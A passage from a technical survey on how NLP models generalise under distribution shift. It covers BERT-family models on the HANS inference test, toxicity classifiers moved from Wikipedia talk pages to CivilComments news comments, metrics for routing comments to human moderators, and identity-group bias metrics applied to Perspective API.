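However, ordinary BERT may already have had much of this ability. Suppose a model assigns an entailment probability of 0.99 to entailed pairs and 0.95 to non-entailed pairs. At the usual threshold of 0.5 it always answers "entailment" and scores 50 per cent on HANS, but at a threshold of 0.97 it would score 100 per cent. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* reports a less extreme version of this pattern, in which BERT-base trained on MNLI could distinguish entailed from non-entailed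 HANS pairs only with a very high threshold. After the model was retrained on the forgettable pairs, the best threshold was 0.5. At least part of the 8-point gain therefore came from making the model less likely to answer "entailment", and may not have required any new knowledge of syntax. Reporting AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, would help separate the two effects.

Results on other tests are also evidence against a broad improvement. The retrained model did no better than ordinary BERT on the hard part of matched MNLI, on a collection of stress tests or on adversarial NLI, a set of pairs that people wrote to mislead models. When the researchers instead chose forgettable pairs with a model that saw only the hypothesis, accuracy on the hard part rose from 76.5 to 78.0 per cent. Each weak model seems to help mainly against the heuristic it has learned.

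Sanh and colleagues' method, a product of experts, had mixed results when they trained BERT-base on SNLI and tested it on several other inference datasets. Compared with ordinary training, it raised accuracy from 69.7 to 74.1 per cent on SciTail, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 55.3 to 49.3 per cent on a set of sentence pairs that each test a particular linguistic skill.

### Tuning on HANS

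Most remedies have settings to choose, such as the size of the weak model or the weight of the ordinary loss. MNLI's development set is a poor guide to these settings, because models can score well on it by using the heuristic that the remedy should remove. But researchers who use HANS to choose the settings can no longer treat it as a test of an unknown shift. Clark and colleagues call tuning on data from the shifted distribution "not an ideal solution". They used a single setting for all their tasks and did no tuning on HANS. Their gain of 3.4 points is the smallest in the table above, but the lack of tuning may not be the reason, because their method also differs from the others.

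Knowledge of HANS can influence a method in other ways. Confidence regularisation has no settings to tune, but Utama and colleagues chose word-overlap features for the weak model because they knew what HANS tests. Their results show that the method can remove a known heuristic, which is useful, but they are weak evidence that it can remove heuristics nobody has found yet. TinyBERT and the bag-of-words model needed no such features, although their designers still judged them partly by the resulting HANS scores.

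Tuning on some HANS pairs and testing on the rest does not solve the problem if both sets contain the same templates, because a model's answers to pairs from the same template tend to be right or wrong together. A stricter procedure would tune on some templates and test on others. Even then, success on HANS would not show that the model had stopped using heuristics unrelated to word overlap.

### Larger models

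Bhargava and colleagues compared models of different sizes without applying any remedy. They trained each model with the standard code from a widely used software library and also with their own code, which produced the MNLI figures below.

| Model | Parameters | MNLI | HANS, standard code | HANS, own code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT-tiny | 4 million | 67.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| BERT-mini | 11 million | 76.3% | 51.0% | 52.3% |
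| BERT-small | 29 million | 78.4% | 50.4% | 51.1% |
| BERT-medium | 42 million | 80.0% | 51.0% | 52.0% |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 84.0% | 54.0% | 69.0% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 86.5% | 72.0% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 87.5% | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90.0% | 80.0% | 82.1% |
| ALBERT-base | 11 million | 84.2% | 66.6% | 69.2% |
| ALBERT-large | 17 million | 85.5% | 70.6% | 70.5% |

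The four smallest BERTs stay near 50 per cent, and accuracy rises only from BERT-base upwards. Accuracy does not depend only on the number of parameters. ALBERT-base uses the same weights in every layer, so it has no more parameters than BERT-mini, yet it does as well as BERT-base on both tests. RoBERTa-base matches BERT-large with about a third of the parameters, perhaps because of its longer pretraining. Among these models, those that do better on MNLI generally do better on HANS, but when a single model was fine-tuned repeatedly, MNLI scores barely predicted HANS scores.

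Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary BERT-base with their own code for four passes through MNLI and got an average of 69 per cent on HANS over 16 runs, about the same as most of the remedies. The standard code gave 54 per cent, and other published scores for ordinary BERT-base range from 50.0 to 62.5. Bhargava and colleagues say that their higher score does not come from a difference in architecture, and they found that longer fine-tuning helps on HANS.

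The comparisons within each study still count as evidence, because they hold the training code fixed. The control with random pairs also makes it unlikely that extra training alone explains the gain from forgettable examples. But a developer who knows only that a remedy reaches 69 per cent cannot tell whether it would improve on a well-trained ordinary model.

Remedies can still help larger models. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, ordinary XLNet-large, another large pretrained model, scored 76.1 per cent on HANS. Retraining it on the bag-of-words model's forgettable pairs raised this to 83.1 per cent on average and 86.8 per cent in the best run, though part of the gain may again come from a change of threshold.

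Changes to the architecture were less successful. Bhargava and colleagues tried encoding the premise and hypothesis separately, so that the model could not match their words directly, but HANS accuracy stayed near 50 per cent. It also stayed near 50 per cent when they tried to remove from BERT's output whatever a simple word-based model had learned. They also froze the pretrained weights and trained only small added layers, hoping to preserve what the model had already learned about language. RoBERTa-large then scored 75.9 per cent, compared with 80.0 when they fine-tuned the whole model with the same code. Most of these results come from single runs, so they are only weak evidence that these approaches cannot work.

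Even RoBERTa-large, at 82 per cent accuracy, gets nearly a fifth of the pairs wrong. If it got 99 per cent of the entailed pairs right, its accuracy on the non-entailed pairs would be only about 65 per cent.

### Prompted models

One might expect prompting to help because it needs few labelled examples, which gives a model less opportunity to learn a dataset's peculiarities. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) tested this idea with RoBERTa-large in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*. They used a template to turn each premise and hypothesis into a text with one missing word. The model predicted the word, and a fixed list mapped it to a label. They fine-tuned the model in this format on only 16 MNLI examples per label.

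On HANS the model got 98.7 per cent of the entailed pairs right and 7.4 per cent of the non-entailed ones, an average of 53 per cent. When its few examples came from SNLI, the figures were 91.3 and 31.7. For the hypothesis "The doctor advised the president", it answered "entailment" whether the premise was "The president was advised by the doctor" or "The president advised the doctor". Its attention weights, which determine how strongly each word influences the processing of the others, hardly changed between the two premises. Researchers disagree about how well such weights explain a model's answers, so the accuracy figures are better evidence.

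The same model averages about 82 per cent on HANS when Bhargava and colleagues fine-tune it on all of MNLI. The set-ups differ, but the comparison suggests that MNLI is not the only source of the heuristic. Pretraining may already lead a model to treat similar sentences as agreeing, and MNLI's rare exceptions may then weaken that tendency. A sample of 48 training pairs will almost never include one.

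Small generative models do no better. In *Comparative Analysis of Different Efficient Fine Tuning Methods of Large Language Models*, Srinivasan, Gumpena and colleagues (2024) trained an OPT model with 125 million parameters to match both the correct labels and a teacher model's probabilities. Over three training passes, its MNLI accuracy rose from 63 to 72 per cent, while its HANS accuracy peaked at 52.5 per cent and fell to 49.8. The study reports only overall accuracy on HANS, so the model may have been guessing or answering "entailment" every time. The researchers had also removed all neutral pairs from MNLI, including some of the exceptions the model could have learned from.

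The largest model in these experiments is Mosbach and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter OPT model, whose success depended on which examples were in its prompt. None of the studies tested the instruction-tuned chat models of 2025 and 2026 or reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, so how such models score on HANS remains an open question. Its short sentences may be easy for them, since they could write down who did what to whom before answering. A fair test would still have to report results for entailed and non-entailed pairs separately, and have the model judge whether the hypothesis must be true, not whether it is probably true.

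### Contamination

HANS may no longer be out-of-distribution for newer models. BERT's pretraining ended in 2018, before HANS existed, and its fine-tuning data came only from MNLI. HANS has been public since 2019, so later models' web training data may include its pairs, labels and templates. Many developers also use instruction tuning, which trains a model on a large collection of tasks written as requests, often including NLI datasets. So a model given no examples in its prompt may still have trained on thousands of labelled inference pairs.

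Training on MNLI during instruction tuning roughly recreates the original experiment, since HANS measures how models generalise from MNLI. Training on HANS, or on pairs made from its templates, removes the distribution shift, which is how BERT reached its perfect score. If a developer does not disclose a model's training data, outsiders cannot easily tell which of these it was trained on.

Contamination makes a high HANS score less informative than a low one, because a model that passes may have learned the templates, while failure despite possible exposure still shows a real weakness. To check for this, researchers could write new constructions in which the same words describe different events, keep them private, and compare accuracy on the old and new pairs. Generating more pairs from the thirty existing templates would not help. A large drop on new pairs that people find no harder would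 suggest that the model had learned the HANS examples or templates.

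## From WikipediaTalk to CivilComments: a toxicity classifier on another site

Inference models trained on MNLI lost at most about a percentage point of accuracy on new genres. Toxicity classifiers perform less well when the source changes. In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues trained BERT-base on Wikipedia comments and tested it on comments from news sites. Its AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.78, but its accuracy rose from 92 to 96 per cent. Both changes depend heavily on how researchers chose and labelled the comments.

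### Comments from Wikipedia's talk pages

Every Wikipedia article has a talk page where editors discuss changes to it, and every user page has one too. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, gathered 63 million talk-page comments from 2004 to 2015. Editors usually remove personal attacks quickly, so a snapshot of the current pages would have missed many of them. The researchers instead went through the full edit history and treated the text added in each edit as a comment. This recovered deleted attacks, but some of the resulting "comments" are only changes to earlier ones.

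In a random sample of 37,611 comments, 0.9 per cent contained a personal attack. That gives a classifier only about 340 attacks to learn from. Wulczyn and colleagues added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around the time of each block. Of these, 16.9 per cent were attacks. Attacks make up 11.7 per cent of the combined set, and more than 97 per cent of them come from the blocked users.

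At least ten crowd workers who had passed a short test judged each comment. They answered the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?", and the majority answer became the label.

The WikipediaTalk classifiers in the Plex study learned to detect toxicity, a broader property than personal attack. For *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, crowd workers judged whether a comment was a toxic or a healthy contribution. Many raters might call "This article is garbage" toxic, even though it attacks nobody personally. The version in TensorFlow's *wikipedia_toxicity_subtypes* has 159,571 training and 63,978 test comments, each labelled by majority vote of its raters. Kivlichan and colleagues used a set of the same total size and counted 21,384 toxic comments, or 9.6 per cent. Only about one in a hundred random comments is an attack, so a share this high probably also reflects deliberate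 sampling.

A classifier can therefore look more precise on the labelled data than it would be on Wikipedia. Wulczyn and colleagues set the threshold of their attack classifier so that false alarms and missed attacks were about equal in number on random comments. At that threshold, it found 63 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 0.34 per cent of the other comments. In 10,000 random comments with 90 attacks, it would find about 57 and raise about 34 false alarms, so more than a third of the flagged comments would not be attacks. If 960 of the 10,000 were attacks and the error rates stayed the same, only about 5 per cent of the flagged comments would not be attacks.

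### Comments from news sites

CivilComments takes its name from a commenting service that the startup Civil sold to news sites. Nieman Lab's *By crowdsourcing moderation duties, the startup Civil is working to improve comments* (2016) describes how it worked. Before their comment could appear, users had to rate the quality and civility of two random comments by other people, then say whether their own was civil. Software provisionally approved or rejected comments, and staff reviewed any that users repeatedly marked as uncivil. Civil's co-founder estimated that the system rejected about 2 per cent of comments.

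The service probably changed the comments in other ways too. According to Coral's *Civil Comments*, writers saw their own comments again after judging other people's, which gave them a chance to reconsider. At the first two newspapers to adopt the system, the number of comments fell by about 25 per cent in the early weeks, and an editor at one of them noticed much less trolling. Some writers may have toned down or abandoned hostile comments before they could be rejected.

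Civil closed the service in 2017 and released an archive of public comments, which Civil Research Data (2018) posted online. The comments appeared on about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, according to Hugging Face's *civil_comments*. The archive should not include comments that the system rejected, because those never appeared publicly.

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, then collected toxicity labels from crowd workers. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes 1,804,875 labelled comments, about 450,000 of which also have identity labels. Raters labelled each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that almost 9,000 people took part and that most comments had 3 to 10 raters.

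The published toxicity score is the share of raters who called a comment toxic, so researchers who need a yes-or-no label must choose a threshold. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), for example, uses the majority view. Borkan and colleagues count 8.0 per cent of the comments as toxic. Kivlichan and colleagues count 50,350 out of 1,999,514, or 2.5 per cent. They do not state their threshold, but they most likely required more than a simple majority.

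### Is the change of site a covariate shift?

In a covariate shift, the comments change but any given comment would keep its label. The two collections differ in both respects:

| | WikipediaTalk | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Talk pages of articles and users | Comment sections of about 50 news sites |
| Years | 2004–2015 | 2015–2017 |
| Usual subject | Edits, sources and editors' conduct | News stories |
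| Moderation before collection | Deleted comments recovered from the edit history | Rejected comments missing |
| Sampling | For the attack labels, random comments plus many by blocked users | Published comments |
| Raters' choice | Toxic or healthy contribution | Very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic |
| Raters per comment | At least 10 for the attack labels | Usually 3 to 10 |
| Counted as toxic | If most raters say so | Depends on the chosen threshold |
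| Share toxic | 9.6% | 8.0% or 2.5% |

Subject and style affect only the inputs. On Wikipedia, "vandalism" usually means a bad edit, while under a news story it is more likely to mean property damage. The letters "thank" were an important feature of Wulczyn and colleagues' attack classifier, and thanks are probably rarer among strangers arguing about politics. Comments also differ in length. A Wikipedia "comment" can be a few words added to an older post, while Civil's format encouraged complete, considered comments. Kivlichan and colleagues also expect the much larger news collection to contain more new words and disguised spellings.

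Moderation and sampling also change the inputs. Civil's users removed some hostile comments, while Wulczyn and colleagues sought out hostile comments. Both choices change how often hostile comments appear in the data, but not how a later rater would judge a given comment, provided the rater sees only its text.

The rating question and the threshold can change the label of an identical comment. A comment that six out of ten raters call toxic is labeled toxic under a majority rule but not under a rule that requires seven. The Wikipedia raters also had to weigh "toxic" against "healthy", while the news raters could answer "Hard to Say", so the same people might have answered the two questions differently.

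This can make a good classifier look bad. A classifier that perfectly predicted the majority of raters' view of every news comment would flag 8 per cent of them as toxic. If the test labels followed a stricter rule, under which only 2.5 per cent were toxic, the other 5.5 per cent would count as false alarms. The classifier's accuracy would then be 94.5 per cent, lower than BERT's.

So "covariate shift" describes only part of the change, but a stricter threshold cannot by itself explain why BERT's AUROC fell. A model that ranked comments perfectly by the share of raters who found them toxic would have an AUROC of 1 at any threshold. The fall must have other causes, such as unfamiliar text, more difficult comments or raters with a different idea of toxicity. To separate these, Kivlichan and colleagues could have asked one group of raters the same question about comments from both sites, then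 compared BERT with a second model trained on news comments, but they did neither.

### Why accuracy rose

The following figures are for BERT-base with ordinary training, averaged over ten runs. The row for always answering "non-toxic" follows from the share of toxic comments in each collection.

| Measure | WikipediaTalk | CivilComments |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 0.973 | 0.780 |
| AUPRC | 0.802 | 0.669 |
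| Accuracy | 92.3% | 96.3% |
| Accuracy of always answering "non-toxic" | 90.4% | 97.5% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0548 | 0.0246 |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0.0245 | 0.0128 |

BERT's accuracy is 2 points above that of the constant answer on Wikipedia and about 1 point below it on the news comments. Its accuracy rose only because non-toxic comments, most of which are easy to label, make up a larger share of the CivilComments test. Kivlichan and colleagues give the same explanation, although one sentence in their paper wrongly says that toxic comments are less rare in CivilComments. The paper's text also gives the fall in AUROC as about 0.28, while its table shows 0.19.

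The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of toxicity and the label, which is 1 or 0, so lower is better. BERT's score more than halves after the move, but a program that gave every news comment a probability of 2.5 per cent would score 0.0245, about the same as BERT. On Wikipedia, the equivalent program would score 0.0865, much worse than BERT.

BERT can still detect some toxic news comments. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises what share of flagged comments are really toxic as the model flags more of them. Random ranking gives an AUPRC equal to the share of toxic comments, so 0.67 is high when only one comment in forty is toxic. Together with an AUROC of 0.78, it suggests that BERT ranked well over half of the toxic comments near the very top and the rest no better than chance. BERT may have learned from Wikipedia to recognise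 crude insults but not contempt expressed in ordinary words, though the scores alone cannot confirm this.

A higher threshold might therefore have improved accuracy, but it would not have recovered the toxic comments that BERT ranked low. The more elaborate methods that Kivlichan and colleagues tried, including averaging the predictions of ten separately trained BERTs, did not recover them either. With ordinary training, AUROC on the news comments stayed between 0.77 and 0.785 for all five methods. Focal loss, which gives easy examples less weight in training, raised it to about 0.80.

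### Choosing comments for human moderators

News sites seldom let a classifier work alone. A common arrangement is for the model to handle most comments and send a limited number to human moderators, which is a form of selective prediction. Kivlichan and colleagues measure how well the two work together with oracle-model collaborative accuracy. The "oracle" is an imaginary moderator who is always right. If moderators can read a share α of all comments, then

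collaborative accuracy = model accuracy + α × review efficiency,

where review efficiency is the share of the reviewed comments that the model would have labelled wrongly. Only those comments add to the score, because reviewing a correct prediction changes nothing.

Take 1,000 comments, of which the model labels 960 correctly. The moderators have time for 20, so α is 0.02:

| How the model picks the 20 comments | Model errors among them | Review efficiency | Collaborative accuracy |
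|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At random | 0.8 on average | 4% | 96.08% |
| By a useful measure of doubt | 8 | 40% | 96.8% |
| With perfect knowledge of its errors | 20 | 100% | 98% |

Tran and colleagues later adopted this measure in the Plex study.

A widely used strategy is to send moderators the comments with the highest toxicity scores. But if the model gives a comment a 99 per cent probability of being toxic, it is probably right, and the review is likely to change nothing. Kivlichan and colleagues compared this strategy with sending the comments the model is least certain about. They measured uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of toxicity. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

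Reviewing uncertain comments raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points in the best cases. It also raised collaborative AUROC by about 0.01 and collaborative AUPRC by about 0.05. On Wikipedia comments, the choice of review strategy improved collaborative AUROC more than any change of model did.

On the news comments, however, when moderators could read 2 per cent of them, the toxicity strategy briefly found more errors per comment than the uncertainty strategy. The researchers think this happened because false alarms are common and have high toxicity scores. The accuracy figures support this. BERT was wrong on 3.7 per cent of news comments, but only 2.5 per cent were toxic, so at least about a third of its errors must have been false alarms. Sites that remove a comment only after a person approves the removal also have a practical reason to review high-scoring comments. For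 them, Kivlichan and colleagues suggest mixing the two strategies.

Accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of teamwork because it doesn't show whether the model is less confident when it is wrong. Average calibration error has a similar weakness. Researchers calculate it by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, measuring the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, with more weight on larger bins. When few comments are toxic, confident and correct "non-toxic" predictions dominate the average.

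Calibration error can be badly misleading, as the program that gives every comment a 2.5 per cent chance of being toxic shows. It is 97.5 per cent confident in "non-toxic" and right 97.5 per cent of the time, so its calibration error is zero. But it is equally uncertain about every comment, so moderators who used it to decide which comments to review might as well choose at random. In a milder case from the real results, focal loss raised BERT's calibration error on the news comments from 0.013 to 0.197, yet models trained with focal loss generally did better in collaboration with moderators.

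Kivlichan and colleagues prefer to test whether ranking predictions by uncertainty places the model's errors above its correct predictions. The AUPRC for this ranking fell from 0.405 on Wikipedia to 0.358 on the news comments, which they interpret as a loss of calibration. That interpretation is doubtful because a random ranking's AUPRC equals the error rate, which fell from 7.7 to 3.7 per cent. AUROC does not depend on the error rate in this way, and for the same ranking it rose slightly, from 0.923 to 0.941. BERT's uncertainty may therefore have been about as useful for finding errors on the new site as on the old one.

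### How far to trust the labels

All of these measures treat the majority's label as the truth, but raters often disagree. Raters were not unanimous on most comments in the personal-attack data, and Wulczyn and colleagues measured a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

They also tested how well people predict each other. On a special set of comments with 20 labels each, they used some of the raters to predict the majority view of ten others:

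| Predictor | AUROC against the majority of ten raters |
|---|---:|
| One rater | 0.885 |
| Three raters | 0.955 |
| Five raters | 0.971 |
| Ten raters | 0.985 |
| Simple classifier | 0.972 |

The classifier used short sequences of characters and no pretrained language model, but it did about as well as the combined judgments of five people. BERT's score of 0.973 on WikipediaTalk was measured on different comments and labels, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that BERT had little room to improve on WikipediaTalk, and that its 0.78 on the news comments is much worse than a single careful reader might achieve.

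The same figures cast doubt on the assumption that the moderator is always right. One person often disagrees with the majority, and the uncertainty strategy makes this problem worse. A model may give a comment a probability of 0.5 because the text is unfamiliar, in which case a moderator can help, or because people are divided about such comments. More training data cannot remove the second kind of uncertainty, and a moderator can make the necessary decision but cannot resolve the disagreement. Collaborative accuracy counts both cases as corrections whenever the majority label differs from the model's answer.

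Keeping the full range of opinions helps with some of this. Wulczyn and colleagues trained classifiers on the share of raters who saw an attack, so a comment that seven of ten raters called an attack counted as 0.7 instead of 1. This improved AUROC in all four comparisons, even though AUROC measures agreement with the majority. Pachinger, Planitzer and colleagues (2025) collected new individual judgements for 1,983 comments from the Wikipedia toxicity data and found that five per comment were enough to capture meaningful patterns of disagreement and help distinguish real differences of opinion from rating errors.

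Collecting more votes does not correct a bias that the raters share. In studies of how Americans judge toxic language, raters who were not Black were more likely to call African American English toxic. Raters who were more conservative or scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were also more likely to do this, and they were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. People outside a group may miss an insult that its members recognise, or object to a word that members use among themselves without hostility. A classifier that learns the raters' bias will be marked correct when it repeats that bias on held-out comments. Testing on a new site will not expose the bias if that site's raters share it.

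Wulczyn and colleagues acknowledge that they knew little about their 4,053 raters, whose idea of a personal attack may differ from that of Wikipedia's editors. Editors who enforce the site's policy apply a written rule, while crowd workers give an opinion about a stranger's comment, so a classifier that agrees closely with the crowd may not follow the rule.

Neither the raters nor the classifiers were given the conversation around a comment. "You would know all about that" could be a compliment or a jibe, depending on what came before. Of the comments immediately before and after one that Wulczyn and colleagues' classifier marked as an attack, 15.6 per cent were also marked as attacks, compared with 0.7 per cent for other comments. The surrounding conversation is therefore useful evidence. It could also change the correct label, since a reply to an insult may seem milder, or a polite phrase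 more cutting, to a reader who has seen the exchange.

Despite these problems, a fall in AUROC from 0.97 to 0.78 is too large to dismiss as label noise, and it gives a developer good reason to distrust the classifier on a new site. A half-point difference between two classifiers is much weaker evidence that one is better, because it could come from closer agreement with one particular group of raters.

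### General language models and the end of Perspective

A general language model can now rate comments when given a definition of toxicity, without fine-tuning on WikipediaTalk. Testing it on CivilComments then measures how closely its interpretation of the definition matches the raters' opinions, rather than how it handles a shift from Wikipedia to news sites. The wording of the prompt also becomes part of the test, because "Is this comment toxic?" and "Would this comment make someone leave the discussion?" may get different answers from a model, as they might from people.

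Contamination is also likely, as with HANS, because both collections have been public for years and Jigsaw used both in open competitions. To test a change of site fairly, researchers would need private test sets of recent comments from two sites, rated using the same question. They should also report AUROC and review efficiency at the actual share of toxic comments, since a test set with a higher share of insults makes false alarms look rarer than they will be in use.

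Jigsaw's Perspective API, a free service that scores the toxicity of text, is a long-standing point of comparison, and its development is closely tied to both collections. Borkan and colleagues used Perspective's rating guidelines to label the news comments, then tested two versions of its classifier on them. By February 2021, Jigsaw (2021) was reporting 500 million requests a day. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after 31 December 2026, and users will get no direct help switching to another tool. Jigsaw's stated reasons are that AI has advanced and that demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen.

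Researchers have used Perspective to label comments, filter training text and grade the output of language models. Some of their results shifted when Jigsaw retrained the model without notice, and after Perspective's closure nobody will be able to repeat the measurements with the original service. The Wikipedia and news comments remain available under open licences, so researchers can still train their own classifiers on one collection and test them on the other. Users of such a classifier will know which comments, raters and threshold its answers depend on, though it will not reproduce Perspective's scores.

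## CivilComments by identity group: when a mention is taken for an insult

A toxicity classifier can learn to treat the name of a group as an insult. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) found this fault in classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments. The classifiers gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences containing words such as "gay", because those words appeared unusually often in toxic training comments. They had learned to use these words as a heuristic, much as models trained on MNLI learn to use word overlap.

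This fault barely affects the overall AUROC, since few comments mention any one group. Researchers can look for it in CivilComments because crowd workers recorded which groups are mentioned in about 450,000 of the comments. The results depend heavily on how researchers divide and score the comments. On the best-known version of the test, an ordinary classifier does worst at catching real insults, the opposite of the error Dixon and colleagues reported.

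### Group names in toxic comments

News comments that mention some groups are toxic far more often than average, as Borkan and colleagues show:

| Comments that mention | Number | Toxic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anything (all comments) | 1,804,875 | 8.0% |
| Women | 53,429 | 13.7% |
| Men | 44,484 | 15.0% |
| Transgender people | 2,499 | 21.3% |
| Heterosexual people | 1,291 | 22.8% |
| Homosexual people | 10,997 | 28.4% |

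A classifier given only the fact that a comment mentions homosexual people should assign the comment a 28 per cent chance of being toxic, instead of 8 per cent. This is statistically sound, but it also raises the scores of the harmless comments, which make up more than 70 per cent of the group.

To isolate the effect of identity terms, Dixon and colleagues inserted 50 of them into simple templates, producing 77,000 sentences. Half of the sentences are clearly toxic and half clearly harmless, whichever term is used. A fair classifier should therefore give "my neighbour is gay" about the same score as "my neighbour is tall".

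To correct this, Dixon and colleagues balanced the training data. Suppose 1,000 training comments contain a certain word and 300 of them are toxic, while the usual rate is 10 per cent. Adding 2,000 non-toxic texts with the same word lowers the toxic share to 10 per cent, so the word alone no longer helps predict the label. They added mostly short texts, because the imbalance was largest in short comments.

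### Three AUCs

The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) lists the metrics that Dixon and colleagues introduced. Two of them compare false positive and false negative rates across identity terms, so they depend on the threshold for calling a comment toxic. A third, pinned AUC, does not depend on a threshold, but it changes with the share of toxic comments in each group. That share varies widely between groups, which makes their pinned AUCs hard to compare.

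Borkan and colleagues replaced it with three AUROCs, which they call AUCs. They divide the comments into those that mention a given group and the rest, the background. They then choose which toxic comments to rank against which non-toxic ones:

| Metric | Toxic comments from | Non-toxic comments from | Meaning of a low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | The group | The group | The classifier confuses toxic and harmless comments about the group |
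| Background-positive subgroup-negative (BPSN) AUC | The background | The group | Harmless mentions of the group outrank insults elsewhere |
| Background-negative subgroup-positive (BNSP) AUC | The group | The background | Toxic mentions of the group rank below harmless comments elsewhere |

A low BPSN AUC warns of false alarms about the group, and a low BNSP AUC warns of missed insults. "Positive" here means toxic.

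Take eight comments with these toxicity scores:

| | Non-toxic | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.80 |
| Mentions the group | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.85, 0.95 |

Within the group, both toxic comments score above both harmless ones, so the subgroup AUC is 1. The BNSP AUC is also 1, because the group's toxic comments (0.85 and 0.95) score above the background's harmless ones (0.10 and 0.30). For the BPSN AUC, the background's toxic comments (0.60 and 0.80) are compared with the group's harmless ones (0.50 and 0.70). The harmless comment at 0.70 outranks the toxic one at 0.60, so only three of the four pairs are in the right order and the BPSN AUC is 0.75. The AUROC for all eight comments is still 15/16, or 0.94, so a developer who checked only that figure could miss the problem.

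No single threshold classifies all these comments correctly. A threshold of 0.45 gets every background comment right but flags both harmless comments about the group. Raising it to 0.75 correctly classifies the comments about the group but misses the background insult that scored 0.60.

An AUC falls only when comments are in the wrong order, so Borkan and colleagues added two metrics for smaller shifts. The positive average equality gap compares toxic comments with toxic comments:

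positive gap = ½ − P(a toxic background comment scores above a toxic comment about the group).

The negative gap does the same for non-toxic comments. Each gap is zero if the two comments are equally likely to score higher, and reaches 0.5 if the comment about the group always scores higher. In the example, both gaps are 0.5.

Borkan and colleagues simulated several kinds of bias to find out which metrics would respond:

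| Simulated scores for the group | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive gap | Negative gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Slightly too high | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Much too high | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Much too low | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Toxic and harmless comments mixed up | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| More spread out, without overlap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

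A slight upward shift in the group's scores leaves the AUCs almost perfect, because one threshold can still separate toxic from harmless comments in both the group and the background. The shift may matter to a site that sorts comments by score, since harmless comments about the group would move up the queue. In the last row, scores vary more for the group than for the background, and none of the metrics reflects this.

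### Two versions of Perspective

Borkan and colleagues applied these metrics to two versions of Perspective's toxicity classifier. Jigsaw had trained the later version on balanced data. On the template sentences, the results for some words were:

| Word | BPSN AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, later version | Negative gap, first version | Negative gap, later version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
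| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

More than half the time, the first version gave a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence about another group. Its subgroup AUC for the word was 0.98, so it could separate toxic from harmless sentences about homosexual people, but it scored all of them too high.

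The later version fixed most of the ranking errors, but harmless sentences still scored too high, and the negative gap for "gay" hardly changed. A developer who looked only at the AUCs would think the problem was nearly solved, because AUC measures only ranking.

Real comments gave lower scores and larger differences between groups than the templates did. Both versions tended to score harmless comments about identity too high, most of all those mentioning Black, homosexual or Jewish people, and least those mentioning men, Christians or Asians. On comments shorter than 100 characters, the later version did better for most groups, but not for Black or Asian people, whose group names had received no extra non-toxic training data. Across comments of all lengths, the two versions differed little.

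Balancing therefore worked where Jigsaw applied it, which was to particular words and mainly in short texts. A longer comment can refer to a group without using any of the listed words, and its other words may have associations that balancing does not remove.

The fault also persisted in other languages. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Tran and colleagues (2022) tested a newer multilingual model on about two million template sentences in 12 languages. Most scores were above 0.7, but the BPSN AUC was 0.5 or lower for the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual".

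### The sixteen groups in WILDS

A suite of five metrics for each of many groups is informative but awkward for ranking models. Jigsaw's public competition combined the AUCs into one number. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) describes the main step, a power mean over nine identity groups. If m₁ to m₉ are the groups' AUCs, then

M = ((m₁ᵖ + … + m₉ᵖ) / 9)^(1/p).

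With a negative p, low values count for more. Suppose eight groups have an AUC of 0.95 and the ninth has 0.70. The ordinary average is 0.92, but with p = −5 the power mean is 0.89.

Koh and colleagues chose a simpler score for WILDS after discussing the choice with the creators of the dataset. They objected to subgroup AUC because it assumes that a site can set a separate threshold for each group. In the eight-comment example, the subgroup AUC was perfect although no shared threshold worked. WILDS instead uses one threshold for all groups and counts correct labels.

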